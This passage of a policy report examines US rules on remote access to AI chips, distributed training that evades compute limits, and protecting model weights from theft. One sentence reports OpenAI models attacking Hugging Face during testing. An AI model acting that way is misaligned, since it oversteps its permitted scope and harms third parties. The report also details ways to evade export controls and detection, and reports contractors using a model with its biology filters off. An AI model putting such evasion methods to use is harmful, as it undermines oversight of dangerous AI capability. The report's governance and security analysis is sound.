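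One proposal was to make cloud companies check who their customers were, as banks must before opening an account. In October 2023 President Biden ordered reporting on foreign use of American cloud services, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with hacking. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

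With these know-your-customer checks, the government would have learned who was renting computing power, but no one would have needed a license. The checks would have applied only to American cloud services, so a Chinese developer could still have rented from a Malaysian operator that owned its own Nvidia chips.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a license for the rental itself. The bill's text in the Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), adds "remote access" to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers. The term means a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Representative Bill Huizenga argued in the House debate that anyone who can't buy an item shouldn't be able to rent it either.

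The bill contains no threshold and no list of chips, so BIS would have to write the restrictions. Latham & Watkins point out that the power would cover many export-controlled items besides AI chips. The Senate version is more specific about the danger. It mentions training models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or conduct surveillance that undermines human rights.

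The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The House passed the current bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. In June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate bill, had argued that BIS had no authority to require a license for this kind of access. BIS avoided the problem by regulating the chips that go into the data center. The new section of the export regulations, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, took effect on November 19.

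BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a license before it exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips that it knows will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. BIS decides each application case by case.

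In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker can't escape the rule by never asking whom a data center serves. But if the buyer deceives it despite reasonable checks, it may not have the knowledge that triggers the license requirement.

The rule also covers changes after the sale. For example, if an operator in Japan buys 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese banks, and the seller has no reason to expect any other use, the seller doesn't need a license under this section. If the operator later lets a Chinese AI company use 1,000 of those chips, the operator needs a license, even though the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster note that the requirement applies to whoever holds the chips at the time, including someone who had no part in the original purchase.

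Export rules often exempt products assembled abroad with only a small share of American parts, but companies can't use that exemption when they know the chips are for a restricted data center.

An operator might try to stay under the limit by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. The rule therefore counts "linked" data centers together, meaning sites whose network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. Unconnected operators appear to count separately, so a Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of several operators, but it would have to split any large training run among them.

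Data centers that already provided this much computing power have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. They must have the license by then, not just have applied for it, so meeting the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS works. The stated penalty for continuing without a license is "future export restrictions", which would stop an operator from getting new chips but let it keep the ones it has.

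### What fits under the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the threshold equals about 758 of them, or about $19 million worth of chips at $25,000 each. To convert TPP into 16-bit operations per second, divide by 16 and multiply by a trillion:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16} \times 10^{12} = 7.5 \times 10^{17}$$

That is the theoretical peak. At 40% utilization, the share of the peak assumed earlier, the cluster does 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the size at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, would take

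$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{17}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 10.6\ \text{years}$$

A developer would need about 29,000 H100s, or 38 times the threshold, to train a very large model in 100 days. The limit therefore rules out training one on a single unlicensed rental, but that rental could still be used for a lot of other work.

| Job | Total FLOP | Time at the threshold |
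|---|---|---|
| Train a very large model | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
| Train a model at the EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, by Epoch AI's estimate | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| Use a model of 100 billion weights to search 10,000 programs for flaws, at 100 million tokens each | 2 × 10²³ | 8 days |
| Fine-tune that model on a billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 33 minutes |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, for example to make it better at hacking or to remove its safeguards. It takes so little computation that a threshold of this size could not prevent it. Running models is also well within the limit. At one byte per weight, a cluster of 758 H100s has enough memory for 21 copies of the open-weight model Kimi K3. A hacking group that already has a good model could do most of what it wants without coming near the limit.

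The five-month figure for DeepSeek-R1 matters more for judging the rule, because R1 was close to the frontier when it came out in January 2025. A company could now train a model of that size on a rental that needs no license. The threshold will also become looser as methods improve. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in two years, and the cluster could train it in 39 days. If the fall were threefold a year, training would take 14 months.

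TPP ignores memory, so customers can also get more out of the limit by choosing their chips carefully. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth, so 758 H200s can run models considerably faster than 758 H100s. The B300 is less attractive for 16-bit work, because a customer could rent only 200 of them, which together have about two-thirds of the 16-bit speed of 758 H100s.

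### Checking the customer

BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from a D:5 country or Macau. In practice, an operator has to identify the company that signs the contract, trace its owners up to the ultimate parent, and find out who will use the machines. Latham & Watkins had already advised cloud providers in March to screen their customers, check where connections come from, and log who uses what.

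A Chinese developer can defeat the first of these checks with a shell company. If an associate registers the company in Singapore, the public register will show a local address and shareholder and no parent company. The operator would have to look at other evidence, such as a deposit paid with a third party's money, as in the Hao Global case. A new company with few employees and no product should also have trouble explaining why it needs hundreds of AI chips.

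Resellers make it harder to trace who uses rented chips. An operator may lease 2,000 H100s to a cloud company in Singapore, which divides them among its own customers. The rule covers indirect access, so the operator needs a license if it knows that Chinese companies use more than the permitted amount. But the operator deals only with the reseller, which holds the customers' names. The operator can require those names in the contract, but a dishonest reseller can invent them. Connection records help only to a limited extent because anyone can route traffic through a server in another country.

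Ownership can be unclear even when nobody is hiding it. Large Chinese technology companies often have a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and some startups move their offices to Singapore while keeping engineers in China. The operator then has to decide where the headquarters really is. An investor in Beijing may have considerable influence over such a startup without being its parent company.

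The exemption for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, creates another difficulty. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But ByteDance runs recommender systems for TikTok and also develops language models, and both kinds of work can use the same chips. An operator could lease thousands of chips to such a company for recommendations and have little idea what else ran on them. To check, the operator would have to inspect the customer's programs or detailed patterns of chip use, and customers have commercial reasons to refuse.

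A cloud operator can repeat its checks on a customer throughout the contract. If it discovers a false identity in the sixth month, it can cut off access that day. But it cannot take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded, so early checks on the biggest contracts are probably the most useful.

### Objections and replies

BIS used an exception in the 2018 export control law to issue the rule without first asking for comments, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Chipmakers had complained about similar treatment in 2025, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, in its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, blamed the lack of formal consultation for what it considered a badly designed rule.

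BIS attributed the text of this rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS now has to explain the rule's definitions to thousands of companies, even though it did not draft them. On the other hand, a long consultation would have given Chinese companies more time to lock in contracts, which some were reportedly already trying to do.

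Lawyers at Morrison Foerster describe some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments as "contestable". Operators who rented chips to Chinese companies before November could reasonably believe, based on the 2009 opinion, that the business was lawful. Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, reads the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without completely overturning it, so companies have to work out which parts they can still rely on.

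The new rule will cost some companies more than others. DayOne, which obtained about $3.67 billion in additional financing in October 2026 to expand in Johor, Malaysia, would have trouble replacing a customer that supplies more than two-thirds of its revenue. Hwang expects operators that serve American technology companies to cope better. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reports that Alibaba also expects its plans for data centers abroad may be affected. Caixin Global mentions industry worries about compliance costs and privacy under the Remote Access Security Act, since stricter identity checks mean collecting more information about customers. The new rule requires many of the same checks.

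Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) asks whether the government needed new requirements or could have achieved as much by enforcing the old ones. That is a fair question about smuggling, but better enforcement could not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips, because most of those rentals broke no rule.

Supporters reply that the rule only makes the law consistent. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", since a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already needed a license to receive the same chips. In the House China committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an end to loopholes that China had used for years. BIS also argues that large amounts of rented computing power could help train and run models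 for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

For training, the argument from consistency is hard to answer, because a developer gets the same model whether it owns the chips or rents them. But the argument ignores that a government can have a rental stopped in a crisis, while it has no control over chips in China. Yet since January 2026 BIS has also been willing to consider licensing sales of H200s to customers inside China, where it would have less control over the chips. Licensing large rentals case by case could preserve some of that control if BIS required operators to monitor their customers and report to it as a condition of approval.

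BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in the export control system. This gives governments in Southeast Asia a reason to supervise data centers that American officials rarely visit.

The Remote Access Security Act would still serve a purpose if the rule took effect. The rule depends on an export, re-export or transfer abroad, and BIS describes its target as computing power in foreign data centers. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia uses hardware that never left the United States, so the rule appears not to apply. The bill would let BIS require a license for that rental too.

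## Detecting training spread across many sites

A developer that rents just under the legal limit from one data center operator can't train a very large model there in a reasonable time. It could try renting the same amount from forty unconnected operators and having all the clusters work on one model. This used to be impractical because chips training a model together had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods need far less exchange, so a government trying to stop a large training run may have to find one spread across many sites.

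### Why a large run is easy to see

Training a frontier model at a single site leaves evidence at every stage. Someone has to order tens of thousands of chips from a few suppliers, build a data center and connect it to the grid. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts xAI's Colossus site in Memphis at 350 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 240. Both are planned to exceed 1,000 megawatts, which would rival the world's biggest aluminum smelters. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that nobody can hide sites like these from satellites and grid monitoring.

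Splitting a run weakens some of these signs much more than others. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling. The 29,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would draw about 41 megawatts in one place, which a utility would have to plan for. A cluster at the rental limit has about 758 H100s and draws roughly 1.1 megawatts, which many existing data centers can supply without new construction. The building looks the same from above whoever the customer is, and the chip purchases don't stand out because the operator bought the chips to rent to anyone.

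The developer still needs as many chips and as much electricity and money in total as it would at a single site, and in practice needs more, because splitting the work across sites makes training less efficient.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Developers usually train a model on several groups of chips by giving each group a copy of the model and its own batch of data. The groups then average their calculated changes, and every copy applies that average before the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in a data center may update each other several times a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over a typical home internet connection would take 5,000 years.

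DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, is a method from 2023 that lets sites work alone for longer.

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps on its own share of the data and ends up with slightly different weights, θ₁ at the first site, θ₂ at the second, and so on.
3. The sites exchange the differences and average them. For *M* sites, the average is

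$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta - \theta_m\right)$$

4. The sites use Δ to update the shared weights, and each starts again from the result.

The copies diverge between exchanges, so the result differs slightly from that of ordinary training. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

Take a model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each. One full set of updates is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If a training step takes 10 seconds, a site has to send

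$$\frac{1{,}600}{10} = 160\ \text{Gbit/s} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1{,}600}{500 \times 10} = 0.32\ \text{Gbit/s}$$

depending on whether it exchanges updates at every step or every 500 steps. It also has to receive the combined result. Links inside modern data centers carry 400 gigabits a second or more, so the first rate is normal within a building but expensive between cities. The second is close to the average download speed of an American home.

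Compression can reduce the traffic much further. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent only the largest changes, in a very short number format, and saved the rest for later rounds. This shrank each update to less than 1/146 of its uncompressed 32-bit size. At that ratio, the 100-billion-weight model would need less than 3 gigabytes per exchange, about the size of a downloaded film.

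These methods mostly serve ordinary engineering purposes, such as keeping a training run going when chips fail. A single failed chip can stall a conventional run, and failures become routine when a run uses hundreds of thousands of chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, describes a method that divides the chips into separate groups, so that the others can continue when one group fails or falls behind. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a system with eight groups spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for the conventional method. The finished models scored about the same on tests.

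The same design would make a covert run harder to stop, because if inspectors closed one site, the others could continue. The developer could also mix chips of different generations. But the Google team compared models of up to 9 billion weights, trained in eight groups connected by a data center network, which is far from training a hundred-billion-weight model across dozens of operators.

### The largest runs so far

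*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates computers in several places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, outside contributors supply the computers and no central body coordinates the work. A company trying to get around a limit would probably use distributed training, which is already routine among the biggest developers. Google trained Gemini across several sites, according to the engineering notes *multicluster training*. These were large data centers with fast connections, so they are weak evidence of how well training would work across small, poorly connected sites.

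The evidence on poorly connected sites comes from decentralized projects. Training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, took about 6 × 10²² FLOP on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent more than eight minutes exchanging updates.

Covenant-72B, finished in early 2026, is over seven times as large. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, contributed to each round. They trained for 20 minutes and exchanged updates in 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5% of the time on training. The model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B on several standard tests, though it was trained on about half as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training data may explain part of the result.

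Rahman puts Covenant's training at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and calls it the largest published run of this type. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 200 times larger. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the biggest decentralized runs used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4.

The gap between decentralized and frontier training has been closing. By Epoch AI's count, the compute of decentralized projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because the projects would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. At its peak, the volunteer protein-simulation network Folding@home had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network worth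 as much as Bitcoin's equipment, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

These comparisons are a good guide to what volunteers might do, but not to what a rich company or government might do, because it can pay for the chips. Such a buyer has to consider how much computing power it would lose by spreading the chips across many sites, and whether anyone would notice.

### How many clusters a large run would need

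The developer can't avoid the problem by using one small cluster for ten years, because newer chips and methods would make the model obsolete before it was finished. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting,

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

where the three terms are the annual growth rates of chip performance per dollar, training efficiency and spending on training. At current rates this gives about four and a half months. A run of 100 days is therefore a realistic choice.

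A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would need 29,000 H100s, assuming the chips reach 40% of their theoretical peak. These would fill about 39 clusters at the rental limit, before any losses from splitting the work.

The assumed 40% utilization may be too high. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights in August 2026 on 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, each with 72 chips. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports a plan to use about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over three months. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives the run's utilization as 21.5%. At that rate, the developer would need about 72 clusters rather than 39. Marin's model activates only a small part of its weights for each token, which makes it harder to run efficiently, so a simpler design might achieve higher utilization.

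Splitting the work adds its own loss. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost the same again, *N* clusters would do the useful work of only

$$\frac{N}{1.5^{\log_8 N}}$$

The developer would then need about 94 clusters to get the useful work of 39, or about 200 at Marin's lower utilization. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because Google's experiments with eight groups found hardly any loss in quality. No published experiment has tested anything close to 94 sites with a model of this size.

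Rahman models a much stricter limit of 16 H100s per site, which researchers at MIRI have proposed for an international agreement. Under this limit, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take about $31 million worth of hardware, but reaching 10²⁶ would take $3.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much for ten times the computation. Rahman attributes this to falling efficiency as more copies of the model train in parallel. Small sites also don't have enough memory for a large model, so the developer would have to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ run would therefore yield a model no better than a well-planned run of about 2 × 10²⁵.

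A low limit on cluster size can therefore work by making large runs very wasteful, even if they remain possible. The American rental limit is almost 50 times higher than MIRI's proposal, and a cluster of that size has plenty of memory. Rahman also recommends counting both memory and speed when deciding which clusters must register. For small sites, this would raise the cost of a covert 10²⁵ run by about half.

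All of these figures concern pre-training. Later stages are easier to spread out, since much of the work is running copies of the model on problems and sending back the results. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model, used more than 800 separate machines this way. A developer that downloaded an open-weight model and only wanted to improve its reasoning or hacking skills could skip pre-training, the stage that requires the most communication between machines.

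### What investigators can look for

**Customer records** are the obvious place to start. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. But each company sees only its own customers. In the example of 39 clusters, the whole run would use 70 million chip-hours, while each operator would see a customer using 1.8 million, which isn't unusual.

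Providers could report large rentals to one office, which would total them by ultimate owner. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Lennart Heim to count a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the count approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Pooling these reports would catch a company that rents everywhere under its own name. It would also help against shell companies if the records included the source of payment and the contract dates, since forty new firms renting similar clusters in the same month would look odd. But the office would need records from operators in many countries, and some would refuse to share them with the US government.

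**Patterns of chip use** can show what kind of work a machine is doing. Ansari cites software that used measurements such as power, network traffic and memory use to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The tests took place in cooperative data centers, and nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to disguise their work. Accuracy falls when training is spread across several providers.

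*Beyond Training* (2026) goes further, warning that low-communication methods can make the activity at each site indistinguishable from non-AI work. This seems too strong for a cluster of 758 H100s. Its chips still have to exchange data with each other at every step, and the operator could see that they were running near full capacity for weeks. But renting AI chips to train a model is normally legal, so recognizing the work as training wouldn't be enough. The operator would also have to know that its customer's model was training in 38 other places.

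Rahman rates **internet traffic** as nearly useless for detecting distributed training by either companies or governments. The sites have to exchange updates, which could in principle reveal that they are working together, but the traffic is encrypted, the volumes are small and data centers send large files all the time for other reasons. Capping the bandwidth of suspicious sites would do little unless governments also slowed everyone else's internet connection.

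**Power use and heat** help mainly to find undeclared sites. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used an average of about 150 kilowatts. A cluster at the rental limit would use seven times as much, so if it were in a warehouse, it might show up on an electricity bill or an infrared image. In a commercial data center, the same cluster would be hard to pick out from the other equipment. Power data alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm.

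**Chip registries** record who owns each chip and where it is. They become more useful when training is spread out, because the developer needs more chips in total. If most chips supported location checks, the checks could expose unregistered sites, and a large group of chips that stopped responding would be a warning sign. Rahman rates this combination as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. It can't yet cover the millions of older chips already in use. A registry is also better at detecting hidden hardware than hidden customers, because it doesn't record who is using a properly registered chip in a Malaysian data center.

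**Whistleblowers** could expose training spread across many sites without any new technology. Buying, installing and repairing chips at hundreds of places takes many people, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would create a similar scheme for chip export violations. Rahman expects these programs to work well against private groups and badly against states, whose employees are harder to reach and protect. Such programs would probably also work less well against a developer that rents its chips, because the operators' technicians maintain the machines and may not know what the customer is doing.

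**Financial investigation and inspections** could connect the sites. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 70 million chip-hours cost about $175 million, and investigators could look for the source of that money. Banks already look for people who split large payments into small ones to avoid reporting rules. Inspectors who find one site may also find contracts, messages or network addresses that lead to others. As a precedent for short-notice visits, the United States and Russia used to inspect each other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year. Because newer training methods tolerate the loss of a site, Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites in a coordinated operation rather than one at a time.

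### Too many false alarms

Even accurate detection software produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose operators worldwide have 20,000 large rentals, and 40 of them belong to one covert run. If a program flags 95% of the covert rentals and 5% of the innocent ones, it will flag 38 covert rentals and 998 innocent ones, so only 3.7% of its alarms will be real. A government that cut off every flagged rental would cut off about 26 innocent ones for each covert one.

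The program would still be very useful for choosing where to inspect. If officials visited 100 of the 20,000 rentals at random, they would have an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 40. If they chose 100 of the flagged rentals, the chance would be about 98%. Splitting a run across more sites gives inspectors more chances to find one, though each site is less conspicuous.

A second signal, such as payments from an unexplained source, would narrow the search. If it also flagged 95% of covert rentals and 5% of innocent ones, independently of the first, both signals would flag about 36 covert and 50 innocent rentals. But real signals are rarely independent. A legitimate young company with foreign investors and a sudden need for chips could trigger several of them.

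The assumed false-alarm rate of 5% is probably too low, and the chance of finding a covert site depends heavily on it. The software Ansari describes had to distinguish AI training from other computing, whereas an investigator would have to distinguish one covert training run from thousands of lawful ones. If half of the innocent rentals triggered an alarm, inspecting 100 flagged rentals would find a covert site only about a third of the time. Rahman warns that even a regulator who finds a site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run.

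### What can stay hidden

The table shows how many clusters, each at the rental limit, it would take to finish a run in 100 days. Both columns assume 40% utilization, and the second also includes Epoch AI's figure for the loss from each eightfold increase in the number of sites.

| Training run | Clusters without losses | Clusters with losses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (about DeepSeek-R1) | 2 | 2 |
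| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU threshold) | 4 | 6 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 39 | 94 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 386 | about 1,600 |

A run of up to about 10²⁵ FLOP could probably stay hidden today. Half a dozen rentals from separate companies would look like ordinary business, and finding them would take pooled records, an informant or luck. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a covert run would require dozens of contracts and cost well over $100 million. Intelligence services and financial investigators would have a reasonable chance of noticing it, but detection would not be routine because there is no system for pooling cloud records. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the developer would need at least 290,000 H100s, about as many as Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic's New Carlisle site, one of the largest data centers in the world. It seems very unlikely that a developer could rent that many chips in pieces below the limit without being noticed.

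These boundaries shift as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a year, training a model with that ability will take four clusters next year instead of the 39 it takes now.

A state that trains inside its own borders has less reason to split a training run across sites, because foreign inspectors can't enter its data centers. Satellite images or other intelligence may reveal a large site in China, but that doesn't stop the training there. For the United States, detecting split runs matters most when Chinese companies use chips in countries that cooperate with American investigators.

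Running a finished model is harder to detect than training one at any scale. Separate copies don't need to exchange anything, so a group could run them in many places with no traffic between the sites. *Beyond Training* notes that many small deployments could together rival one large one while each stays below a detection threshold. For these cases, it relies instead on controls on the chips themselves.

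## Keeping model weights and outputs from being copied

A lead in chips protects a model only until someone copies it. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s working for 100 days, and a thief who gets the finished weights can skip all of it. If the model has a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each, the file is one terabyte. It fits in the memory of 13 H100s, and over a connection of 10 gigabits a second it leaves the data center in

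$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 13 minutes.

RAND, a research organization with long ties to US national security work, says at least one leading model, and possibly a second, has leaked irreversibly (RAND, 2024). It cites news reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

A thief can also take a model before its developer releases it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* considers this more serious than the theft of a released model, because unreleased models are more advanced than anything on the market and some help build the next generation. Attackers who steal such a model could use it before defenders have access to it.

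### Slowing the copy down

Model weights are harder to steal when the file is large, because copying time is the file size divided by the speed of the outbound connection. A cap on outbound data can therefore raise the copying time from minutes to years. The second column of times assumes that the thief first shrinks each weight to 4 bits, which usually leaves a model that still works well.

| Limit on outbound data | One-terabyte model | The same model at 4 bits |
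|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 143 years |

The last row is RAND's example for a server where researchers may run any code. Part of a model may be dangerous on its own, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file. Stealing that much through the slowest connection would still take 29 years.

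In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave its network, which it called preliminary. Its systems also monitor outbound traffic for unusual activity and can block it. The company hopes to lower the limits enough that a thief who already controls much of its network would probably be caught before they finished copying the model weights.

A cap is harder to use on machines that serve customers, because their answers are outbound data too. At 1,000 tokens each, the 30 billion answers mentioned earlier come to about 120 terabytes of text, or 120 times the size of this model, so a thief who could disguise weights as answers would have plenty of room. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about whether such caps work and whether they would harm legitimate use. For these machines, what the traffic contains probably matters more than how much of it there is. RAND's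 stricter designs route traffic through simple hardware that can only pass on requests and replies, while monitoring software looks for replies that don't read like text.

Hardware can also keep the weights unreadable to people who control the server, including an intruder with an administrator's password. With **confidential computing**, the weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. The processor generates the key, never releases it, and runs only approved code, which can send out answers but not weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although in 2024 the versions for AI chips did not yet protect against someone with physical access to the machine.

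Insiders are the other weak point. If a foreign intelligence service has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of recruiting any given person who can copy the weights, its chance of recruiting at least one that year is 63% when 1,000 people can copy them and 2% when 20 can. RAND suggests letting at most 20 people make copies, and only with the approval of several others. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code under an output cap. Some of RAND's experts wanted far fewer people to have access, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

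These limits cover only people, but AI agents now work inside the labs too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while being tested. An agent that can access the weights needs at least the same restrictions as an employee.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It also defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should withstand.

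| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside testing |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few copies, no direct reading of the weights, two independent layers of defense |
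| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware caps on outbound data, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

A security layer counts as independent if it would hold even if every other layer failed. The most capable states may know of flaws that nobody else has found, so the higher security levels are based on the assumption that several layers will fail.

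The levels are based on expert opinion, and nobody certifies companies against them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed much more about the top ones. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and expected some of the necessary measures to take about five years. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, a group trying to turn level 5 into a standard AI companies could adopt.

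Level 3 would keep out most criminals, who would struggle to run a trillion-weight model at scale anyway. It would not reliably keep out Russia, Iran or North Korea, which can't train a frontier model and would have to steal one.

### Where the developers stand

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it, according to two people familiar with the matter. Their assessment appeared in a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

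Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact grade, but Anthropic conceded the main point in its own risk report from August. It said that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer meets the standard needed to protect against them.

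In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors had been using its models without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few people at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of these models, Mythos Preview, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic found out through an outside tip, but it then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Because the contractors never had the weights, cutting off their access ended the problem.

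A training method may take only five minutes to explain, so a spy can steal one without copying a terabyte of data. RAND notes that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. A stolen method is worth less than stolen weights because the thief still has to train a model, though the training may need much less compute. Some discoveries are valuable even without a model. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards. A cap on data transfers designed to stop the theft of a terabyte would do little to protect a program of ordinary size.

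The companies have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to deal with foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). To reach level 4 or 5, according to Rosen, they would also have to isolate systems, control suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow the development of new models. A company that does this alone risks falling behind its competitors, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

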